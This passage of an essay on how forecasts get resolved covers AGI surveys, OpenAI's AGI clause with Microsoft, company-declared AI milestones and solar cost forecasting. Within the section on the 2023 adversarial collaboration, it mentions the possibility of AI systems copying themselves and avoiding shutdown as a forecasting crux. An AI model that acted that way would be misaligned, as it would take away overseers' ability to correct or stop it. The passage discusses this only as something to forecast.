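| World GDP above 115% of its earlier peak by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |

The superforecasters thought the growth threshold was less than a third as likely as AGI by 2070. They apparently expected that even AI able to replace human workers would often not produce 15% growth by then.

The last two rows use the same rule, and any world that meets it by 2070 has also met it by 2100. The figures in the bottom row should therefore be at least as high as those above them, but they are lower for all three groups. One likely reason is that the 2070 question used the label "transformative AI", while the 2100 question asked only about GDP. Respondents may have based their answers on the label rather than the rule. The institute also offered no reward for accuracy in this survey, so some people may have answered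 quickly.

### A majority of a panel

In another question from the 2022 tournament, forecasters estimated when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists, which left the definition to him. The superforecasters' median probability was about 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. Hadshar reports that in the same tournament they gave the growth threshold a 2.75% chance by 2100.

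The institute now asks a similar question about a whole group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and the general public. In spring 2026 LEAP asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panelists would agree that AGI exists. It then asked when this would happen if it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that:

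- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job;
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

AI systems are compared with people's performance in 2025, so the standard won't change if professionals later get better by using AI. A company's secret internal system wouldn't count, nor would a system that cost six times as much as a person.

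The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The institute's heading is that most experts expect AGI before 2100, with a median forecast of 2050, but this omits the condition that the panel agrees this century. If there is a 20% chance that it doesn't, the chance that it agrees by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 if we draw a straight line between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is approximate because medians from different people don't combine exactly. A footnote to the same post describes AGI as beating top human performance on most non-physical work, which differs slightly from the definition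 above.

An opinion question has a great practical advantage. The institute can settle it by sending out a survey, without waiting for anybody to run a test in every occupation. But, as with an ambiguous question, the forecast then covers both what AI will be able to do and what people will say about it:

> P(majority agrees) = P(agrees | AGI) × P(AGI) + P(agrees | no AGI) × P(no AGI)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will exist by 2040. If it does, she gives a 60% chance that most panelists will agree by then that it exists. If it doesn't, she gives a 10% chance that they will say it does. She therefore forecasts a 35% chance that most panelists will say AGI exists by 2040. Another forecaster with the same views about AI, but who expects experts to recognise it faster and uses 90% instead of 60%, would forecast 50%.

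The panel's opinion may not follow the facts closely. The definition requires superiority in every occupation, so a panelist who knows of one exception could refuse to agree for years. Other panelists may apply a looser definition of AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, in which 22.3% said that AGI already existed. Under that poll's definition, a system only had to match a well-trained person across a broad range of intellectual tasks. The panel's membership may also change, since it began in 2025 and most of its members may be different people by 2050.

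Forecasters also influence each other's opinions, as with reciprocal scoring. Teams in the 2022 tournament cited Metaculus, Cotra and the AI Impacts survey to support their forecasts. Sarma and colleagues argue that the move towards earlier dates is more convincing because it appears in several independent methods, including surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. However, the people using these methods have often read each other's results.

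### How the short-range forecasts came out

Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts that could be used to check anyone's calibration. However, LEAP includes some questions that resolve within a year or two.

One survey question was about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best system would solve 14% of the test's hardest problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level the median expert had predicted for the end of 2030.

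The problems on LiveCodeBench Pro change over time, and GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the set from the third quarter of 2025. A later set could be harder, so this score might overstate how well the model would do on new problems. The institute says this doesn't affect the outcome, because the question will resolve at 33% or higher.

The institute's September 2025 study of the accuracy of the 2022 tournament's forecasts also found that experts had underestimated progress on benchmarks. LEAP's forecasts of task length looked cautious too, since by May 2026 a model had nearly reached the length that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

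Forecasters surveyed by Epoch AI did better. Epoch found that their median forecast was mostly accurate on five benchmarks related to AI research. They had shorter timelines than LEAP's experts, but the two surveys used different benchmarks, so the comparison is weak evidence that people with short timelines understand AI better.

Benchmark results also do little to settle disputes about AGI, since people such as Lifland and Erdil can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. To learn about the long run, forecasters need short-term questions whose answers would change their minds.

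### Choosing questions by how much they would change a belief

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for questions whose answers would change forecasts of the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, with AI as a proximate cause. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and asked each for events that would substantially change their estimate. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, either outright or given an earlier event in the tree. The team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

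Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their view of extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen. This gives the question's value of information, which is the amount it is expected to move the forecaster's belief. One simple version uses squared differences, like the Brier score. If U is extinction and C is the nearer event, the value is

> P(C) × (P(U | C) − P(U))² + P(not C) × (P(U | not C) − P(U))²

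Suppose a forecaster gives U a 10% chance and C a 20% chance. If C happens, she will raise her estimate of U to 30%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 5%. The value of learning whether C happens is the expected squared change in her estimate of U, which is 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.01. Learning whether U itself will happen would have a value of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the question about C provides about 11% of the maximum. An event that would raise her estimate to 90% but has only a one in a thousand chance of happening would provide less than 1%.

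McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions from the interviews with the ten AI questions with the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher for informativeness than any of the ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among those resolving from 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

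Even the best questions provided only a small part of the possible information. The top one, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.34% of the maximum. It would also be a poor early warning, since it would resolve "yes" only after the deaths. The second, at 3.55%, could resolve "yes" if AI systems in some country froze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year. The Kapor–Kurzweil Turing test bet, one of the more informative platform questions, scored 0.27%. These forecasters saw almost no connection between whether a machine passes the Turing test by 2029 and extinction, though the result might be more informative about when AGI will arrive.

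Only eight people rated the questions, so these averages could easily change in a larger study. The eight were also fairly sceptical about AI risk. The experts found different questions informative, and cared more about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The method also took a lot of work, with more than 20 interviews and 75 carefully worded questions.

In April and May 2023, the institute's adversarial collaboration, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were worried about AI. They read, forecast and argued over eight weeks, with the sceptics spending a median of 80 hours and the concerned group 31. They looked especially for cruxes, meaning questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change each side's view of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe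 by 2100.

The discussions barely brought the two groups closer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%, and many participants said the arguments hadn't caused their changes. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes, although people often argue about them. The institute notes that a single question was unlikely to close most of the gap,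 because the two sides would already disagree less if one could.

Sarma and colleagues also conclude that different definitions explain some of the disagreement about AGI, but that much remains even among people who share a definition and the same data. In the collaboration, for example, the sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. But when the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

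## Milestones that AI companies declare themselves

AI companies can gain or lose by saying that AGI exists, unlike the experts on LEAP's panel, who have little at stake. These companies set milestones for their own products, hold most of the evidence and often announce the result, so the same company can be the forecaster, the data source and the resolver. OpenAI's AGI milestone is the best-documented example, because the company's contract with Microsoft depended on it for almost seven years.

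### From a charter to a contract

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is more specific than "human-level intelligence", but the charter gives no way to measure it. "Most" could refer to tasks, jobs or wages, and the definition covers physical work as well as desk work. Suppose physical work makes up 40% of the value of all work, and an AI system can't do any of it. The system would then have to outperform people at five-sixths of the remaining work, by value, to reach half of the total.

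The charter also promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Howard's clairvoyant couldn't say when this trigger had been met, because she has no probabilities to report. OpenAI would presumably have to estimate its rival's chances itself, and a low estimate would let it keep competing.

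OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* gives a second definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". It omits the first one's reference to work, the part that outsiders had the best chance of checking.

These ambiguities began to matter commercially in 2019, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a loose reading of the term and Microsoft from a strict one. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare this too early.

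A 2023 agreement reportedly set a financial test for AGI. Willison quotes TechCrunch's summary of a report by The Information, which said that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had the "ability to generate" the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder describes this test as an addition to the one in the charter, so the systems would also have had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

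Accountants can count profits, but judging an "ability to generate" them also requires a prediction. Profit is also a poor proxy for general intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion over many years from fairly ordinary chatbots, or it could build a system that outperforms every human and earn little because rivals had built one too and competition had driven down prices. The test mainly protected Microsoft, because OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

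### The panel and the end of the clause

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but that an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 whatever the panel decided.

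The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration but not a late one, because it would act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* noted that the companies had not said who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. Without that information, outsiders might have learned the panel's verdict but could not have checked it.

A lot of money still depended on that verdict. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at about 20% of OpenAI's revenue. If the payments stopped, Microsoft would lose about $20 for every $100 of OpenAI's revenue, and its 27% stake in OpenAI would give it a claim to only about $5.40 of the savings.

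Reuters compares the clause with contracts in industries that have learned to avoid vague triggers. Catastrophe bonds pay insurers after disasters such as hurricanes, and a dispute over what one bond covered after a 2008 hurricane led to a five-year legal fight. Newer bonds use triggers that are easier to observe, such as the wind speed at a named location. When a company buys the maker of an experimental drug, part of the price may depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves the drug by a certain date. AGI has no equivalent measurement or regulator. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, suggested that the real benchmark was the world economy growing by 10%. That is measurable, but the payments would have continued for a very long time under it.

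In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). They amended the deal on 27 April. According to the announcement (OpenAI, 2026), the payments now run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

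| Version | Who decided | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Charter definition, 2018 | OpenAI | Performance on particular kinds of work, with no rule for adding them up |
| Reported profit test, 2023 | OpenAI | Profits already earned, but not the ability to earn them |
| Expert panel, October 2025 | OpenAI, then the panel | The verdict, if the companies published it |
| Amended deal, April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing, since the payments no longer depend on AGI |

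The change meant that Microsoft no longer risked losing its payments because of a declaration, and OpenAI could call a product AGI without starting a contractual dispute. But it also removed the only announced procedure for someone outside OpenAI to verify such a claim. AGI may still matter in other deals. Reuters cites a report that part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI.

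### "I think we're there"

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I think we're there", according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). He left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) describes his statement about AGI as a personal belief.

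Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term". His remark and Brockman's, both reported in Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, are compatible if Brockman was using the term for marketing, which is Siegler's (2026) view in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

Journalists applied different definitions. Constantin used "generally smarter than humans", while Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used the charter's definition. The charter's definition is better for checking the claim because it at least refers to something people can observe.

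Astra made clear progress on the "highly autonomous" part. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor. But Astra scored only 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. These percentages aren't shares of the economy's work, and without human scores on the same tasks they don't show whether Astra outperforms people.

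OpenAI's GDPval test, which covers economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, comes closer to the charter's wording. But techtrenches.dev's *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* reports that neither the launch announcement nor the system card included a GDPval score. A high score wouldn't have settled the question, because GDPval consists of one-off tasks and most jobs involve work that continues for months. Still, a GDPval score would have been more relevant than several of the scores OpenAI published.

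Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules the system has to work out for itself, using a setup that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. It scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which the ARC Prize Foundation, the benchmark's organiser, uses to compare models from different companies. The standard setup makes that comparison fairer, but the other may be closer to how people would use the model. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the foundation called Astra the best model it had ever tested but said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the benchmark's puzzles are closed worlds with fixed rules.

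Gary Marcus, who had already argued that AI fell short of the original standards for AGI, also disputed the claim. His bet with Brundage lists the tasks that will decide it, but Brockman didn't name any result that would have shown he was wrong.

### Betting on an announcement

Prediction markets let people bet on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027. This is much easier to settle than whether OpenAI will build AGI, which would require tests, comparisons with humans and probably a panel. To settle the announcement question, someone only has to read what the company has published by 31 December 2026, so Howard's clairvoyant could answer it without deciding what intelligence is.

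She would still need to know who speaks for OpenAI and which words count as an announcement. Brockman is the company's president, and he closed the briefing at an official launch by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Franzen wrote that the company said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI. But Brockman was giving a personal view, and Business Standard notes that the launch materials made no formal claim. According to a report that Siegler quotes, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

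Brockman's remark probably doesn't qualify if the rules require the company to formally state that it has achieved AGI, but it probably does if they accept any public claim by a senior executive. Under the looser rule, the question might have been settled months before Astra existed, since Reuters reports that Altman said "we built AGI" on a podcast in late 2025. As with Time's Person of the Year, bettors can disagree about who should be paid even when they agree on the facts.

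Even a perfectly worded contract on whether a company will announce AGI measures only what the company says. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that OpenAI has built AGI. She puts the chance of an announcement at 60% if it has and 30% if it hasn't. An announcement would then double her odds from 1:4 to 1:2, which raises her probability to only 33%. If the company never announces AGI, that is also weak evidence, because it might have legal or political reasons to avoid the word.

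The market price of a bet on an AGI declaration can also change without any change in the technology. Until April 2026, a declaration would have brought in the expert panel and started a dispute over a fifth of OpenAI's revenue. After that, the company had much less to lose by declaring AGI, so a trader should probably have raised her estimate of the chance of an announcement even if she thought progress had stopped. Some of OpenAI's staff can also know the outcome in advance, or choose it, which isn't true of most events people bet on.

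### Ninety percent of whose code?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, forecast that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. The forecast had a number and a deadline, which passed in September 2025. But he didn't attach a probability, so nobody can give the forecast a Brier score, and he didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it.

In October 2025 Amodei said that the forecast had come true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. Critics judged it wrong because they took "the code" to mean code in general. Both sides could be right about the facts, since a few heavy users of AI have little effect on the overall share. For example, if companies where AI writes 90% of the code produce 5% of the world's code, and AI writes 30% everywhere else, the overall share is 33%.

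Graders can also disagree about a single company. Suppose its programmers add 10,000 lines to its products in a week, 7,000 of them written by AI. They also use 30,000 lines of temporary code, such as scripts they run once to test something, and AI writes 29,500 of those.

| What the grader counts | Written by AI | Total lines | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code added to products | 7,000 | 10,000 | 70% |
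| All code | 36,500 | 40,000 | 91% |

The forecast fails on the first count but succeeds on the second. A grader would also need a rule for lines that AI wrote and a person corrected, and for lines that a person began and AI completed.

None of these counts measures how much of the programmers' work AI was doing. Amodei said that programmers would still have to specify what the software should do. A programmer who spends most of the day on design and checking could let AI write every line and still be busy. AI also makes code easier to produce, so people may make more of it, which would raise AI's share even if they wrote as much by hand as before.

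### The research intern

OpenAI set itself the goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defined the milestone, measured its own systems and announced that month that it had met the goal. This claim was easier to check than Brockman's in one respect, because the company had committed to a date beforehand. But people outside OpenAI can check the date much more easily than the result.

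Interns work under supervision, so a system's score depends on how much help is allowed. Suppose a system completes 80 of 100 research tasks, but a researcher has to step in during 45 of those 80. Its success rate is 80% with help and 35% without it. Researchers also tend to give an AI system the jobs they expect it to manage, so its success rate in everyday use will probably be higher than its rate on everything a human intern does.

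OpenAI's next goal is a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, plan to wait until then to decide what counts as one. They prefer this to looking for a definition of AGI that pleases everybody. This is a bad way to set a milestone, because by then they will know what their systems can do and could choose a definition that those systems meet.

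### Company data and outside judges

Companies have a reasonable case for measuring their own milestones. Only they can see all their code, their failed experiments and the models they haven't released. An outsider who tests the public version a few months later is testing a different system, perhaps with weaker tools and more restrictions. A company's researchers are also better placed to judge whether a result was useful or merely looked impressive. And companies can't publish everything, since competitors could learn what they are working on from a full list of research tasks.

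But this is mostly an argument for using the companies' data, not for letting them decide the outcome. A milestone helps a company attract investors, customers and staff, and that incentive can affect the result even if nobody lies. In the example above, an honest employee could report either 70% or 91%, and would probably find good reasons to prefer 91%.

An outside resolver could set the milestone's definition before the deadline and then examine a random sample of the company's records, including failures, under a confidentiality agreement. Google DeepMind accepted a similar outside check in 2025, when the Mathematical Olympiad's coordinators marked its answers. Outside groups such as METR already measure the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

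A small sample would be enough to catch a serious exaggeration. If a company claims its system succeeds on 90% of tasks and the true figure is 70%, the chance of finding at least 45 successes in a random sample of 50 is less than one in a thousand. But the resolver would need to draw the sample herself from a complete list of tasks. If the company leaves out the tasks its researchers gave up on, even a random sample of the rest will overstate the system's success rate.

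## Solar costs and fusion gain in energy forecasting

Solar panel prices are public, and published figures go back to 1975. Researchers have used these figures to test ways of predicting costs, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to score. Some energy thresholds, such as "grid parity" for solar power and "ignition" for fusion, sound clear but depend on what the forecaster compares.

### From a trend to a probability

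The price of solar panels has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. Anyone who extends that line can say that the price will halve in about seven years, but a single date gives no idea of how wrong it might be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned the line into a probability. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year's change is a steady trend plus a random shock:

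> log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

The drift, μ, is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper, and K is the standard deviation of the shocks. Equal percentage changes in price produce equal changes in its natural logarithm, so halving the price always lowers the logarithm by 0.693, whether the price drops from $10 to $5 or from $1 to 50 cents.

Shocks are permanent in this model. If a shortage of silicon pushes up the price of panels, the next forecast starts from the higher price and doesn't assume a return to the old trend line. The shocks therefore add up, and forecasts become less certain the further ahead they look. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from past data, and any error in it counts again every year. If she uses m years of data, the variance of her forecast after t years is

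> K² × (t + t²/m)

The t term comes from the shocks, and the t²/m term comes from error in estimating the drift. The two terms are equal when the forecaster predicts as far ahead as her data go back.

Suppose the drift is −0.10 a year, K is 0.15 and m is 30. After ten years the expected change in log cost is −1.0. The variance is 0.0225 × 13.33 = 0.30, so the standard deviation is about 0.55. Half of today's cost corresponds to a change of −0.693, which is 0.56 standard deviations above the expected value. Under a normal distribution, the probability that the cost will be below half of today's is therefore 71%.

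| Years ahead | Cost is below half on that date | Cost has been below half at any time by that date |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 38% |
| 7 | 51% | 60% |
| 10 | 71% | 79% |

The last two columns differ because the cost could dip below half in the sixth year and be back above it in the seventh. The last column assumes that somebody watches the cost continuously. With one reading a year, the resolver would miss some brief dips, and the probability would fall between the two columns. Forecasters who agree completely about the technology can therefore give probabilities almost ten percentage points apart if one question says "in 2033" and the other says "by 2033". The last column suits a ladder of dates like the one forecasters A and B filled in, because a threshold crossed once counts as crossed for every later date.

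### Testing the model on the past

Farmer and Lafond started with cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Most were chemicals, but the list also included transistors, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer. For each technology, they chose a past year, fitted the model to the five yearly cost changes before it, and forecast the cost in each later year, up to 20 years ahead. Repeating this for every possible starting year gave 6,391 forecasts.

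The errors grew with time at about the rate the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted, apparently because good and bad years tend to cluster. Farmer and Lafond accounted for this by adding a correlation between neighbouring shocks, which changes the chances of being below half on the date in the illustration to about 34%, 50% and 66%. The forecasts weren't significantly biased up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than the model predicted.

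The 53 technologies in the test were chosen using the whole record, including years that a forecaster in the past could not have seen. The 13 technologies dropped included crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose costs rose over the period. Someone who had seen the cost of one of these fall for five years might have forecast a further decline that never came. The test therefore probably understates how often a promising trend stops, just as scoring only the AI milestones that have happened overstates the accuracy of people who expect everything soon.

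Their forecast for solar panels is a fairer test because they made it before the outcome. It used 33 years of data and started from a 2013 price of $0.82 a watt. Its parameters give a median of about $0.30 for 2023. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the typical cost of a panel in 2023 at $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 a watt in 2013 dollars, so the price fell slightly faster than the median forecast.

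This is a good result, but the forecast's 95% range for 2023 was so wide, from about 7 cents to $1.29, that a miss was unlikely. A more demanding test is whether the price would be below half its 2013 level. The model gave this a 66% chance and it happened, so the forecast earns a Brier score of just over 0.11. The model also gave a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, which now looks very unlikely.

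A resolver would also need to know which price to look up. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) combines figures from three sources and has used benchmark prices for panels sold in Europe since 2010. It excludes installation and all other equipment, which now cost more than the panel.

### Wright's law

Panels don't get cheaper just because time passes. Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft costs, links cost to cumulative output, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

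> cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

If cost is proportional to cumulative output raised to the power −b, and b is 0.32, every doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by about 20%. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) calls this power law the prevailing way of extrapolating costs. The alternative, a steady percentage fall each year, is a general form of Moore's law, which originally described transistors.

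The two methods give the same forecast as long as output grows exponentially. If the logarithm of cumulative output rises by 0.3 a year and b is 0.32, log cost falls by 0.096 a year, almost exactly the drift in the illustration above. If the rise in log cumulative output then slows to 0.1 a year, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall by only about 3% a year, while the trend in time still predicts nearly 10%.

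Past data can't easily show whether Wright's law or Moore's law is right. Nagy and colleagues compared several forecasting rules in 2013, and Farmer and Lafond describe the two laws as roughly tied for first place in that comparison. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, and that their forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Output had grown roughly exponentially for most of the technologies, so the tests contained few cases in which the two laws would disagree.

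Solar power should soon provide such a case. Baumgärtner and Farmer estimate that, at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Extending the cost trend over time, they forecast a median cost for solar electricity of $8 per megawatt-hour (MWh) in 2050. Wright's law gives $12 to $15 under plausible assumptions about how much the world builds. They consider this gap small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast.

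Their wind forecast shows another way a trend can mislead. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, haven't fallen at all. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, so the total falls more slowly. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect wind power to cost about $43 per MWh in 2050 and never to fall much below $35. A single line fitted to the total cost would miss this floor.

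In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) used similar methods to forecast the costs of solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen). They also collected 2,905 earlier projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, all from large models of the economy and climate. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but the actual fall was about 15% a year. Over the decade, the average projection amounts to a fall of 23% and even the highest to less than 50%, while the actual fall was about 80%.

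Way and colleagues' forecasts depend on how many panels and turbines the world builds, so they worked through three scenarios. They concluded that a rapid move to clean energy would probably save many trillions of dollars compared with staying on fossil fuels, even without counting climate damage. A future resolver could put the actual number of panels into their formula and compare the predicted cost with the real one. This would test the formula separately from any guess about how many panels get built, but it wouldn't show whether the move to clean energy had saved trillions.

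### What the agencies projected

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy countries, publishes an annual *World Energy Outlook* that governments and companies use for planning. Its poor record on solar power is well known. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares successive editions with actual installations. In each edition's main scenario, annual additions of solar capacity stay about level from then on. The next edition starts from a higher figure, because installations have grown, and then shows additions staying about level again.

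The 2018 *Outlook* projected that yearly solar additions would fall to 90 gigawatts (GW) by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world added more than 500 GW in 2025, according to *Renewable power generation costs 2025*, a report from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). A study of every *Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine describes, found that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate but those for solar were much too low.

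People who extrapolated growth made mistakes in the other direction. In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond noted that solar had grown by 42.5% a year for thirty years and would reach 20% of the world's energy use in 2027 if that growth continued. They presented this as a rough extrapolation without proper error estimates. Solar will almost certainly fall far short of that share, because it supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only part of energy use. Farmer and Lafond contrasted their estimate with an IEA scenario in which solar panels supply 16% of electricity in 2050, a figure that now looks too low.

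The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) checks its own forecasts in the *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective*, which compares the main projection in each past edition with what happened. For solar power in 2021, EIA reports an average absolute difference of 53.5% across editions. This average combines old forecasts with very recent ones. The 2020 edition was off by 10.6%, and the 2021 edition by 2.4%.

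Percentage errors also make low projections look better than high ones. A projection of a tenth of the true figure is 90% too low, while one of ten times the true figure is 900% too high. The two errors are the same size on the logarithmic scale that Farmer and Lafond use.

Part of the dispute has been about the data. EIA's *Wind and Solar Projections from the U.S. Energy Information Administration* (2016) answered an article that accused the agency of understating 2014 solar generation by 50%. The agency said its figures were virtually identical to the critics' once it included small systems, such as rooftop panels. But in 2022 it acknowledged that patchy pre-2014 data on small systems had contributed to its measured errors.

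### Scoring a scenario

The agencies object, reasonably, that many of the figures graded this way aren't forecasts. The EIA's main projection, the Reference case, assumes that current laws stay in place and that tax credits end on the date in the statute. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) describes the agency's projections as "not statements of what will happen but of what we believe could happen" given those assumptions. Congress extended the wind and solar credits several times, so the Reference case projections for wind and solar tended to be too low.

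Readers often treat the IEA's scenarios as forecasts. TaiyangNews' headline *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* does this with a figure from a scenario. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) calls the IEA's solar forecasts "wildly wrong", but also quotes the agency's description of its *Outlook* as the "most authoritative source of energy-market analysis and projections". The IEA can expect people to plan around projections it advertises this way.

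A scenario is a claim about what happens if a condition holds. The strict way to score it is to annul it whenever the condition fails, as forecasting platforms do with conditional questions. But governments change their energy laws so often that this rule would annul nearly every long-range scenario, and we could never find out whether the models behind them were any good. A better method would be to rerun the old model with the laws that governments actually passed, leave its other assumptions unchanged, and score the result, because any remaining error would come from the model.

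The assumption that laws stay constant almost certainly doesn't explain all of the error in the solar forecasts. The EIA attributes the fast growth partly to repeated extensions of the tax credits, but also to rapid falls in cost and better output per panel or turbine. Holding laws constant didn't require the agency to miss the falls in cost or the better output. The assumption also can't explain all of the IEA's record, because Koomey found the same flat line in a scenario that included new policies.

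Scenarios usually come without probabilities. An agency's high and low cases don't work well as the ends of a range. In some years, US natural gas production was higher than in the EIA's case for unusually plentiful supply. Without a stated probability, it is unclear whether this should have surprised anyone.

In its newest self-evaluation, the 2025 retrospective published in March 2026, the EIA found that wind and solar had grown faster than projected since the 2010s and that nuclear power had stayed fairly close to projections. The agency has replaced its printed tables of average errors with a larger data file, so outsiders can check many more of its scenarios but have to calculate the errors themselves. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, also concludes that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for cutting emissions.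 He finds biases in the usual way of fitting S-curves, which describe growth that speeds up and then levels off.

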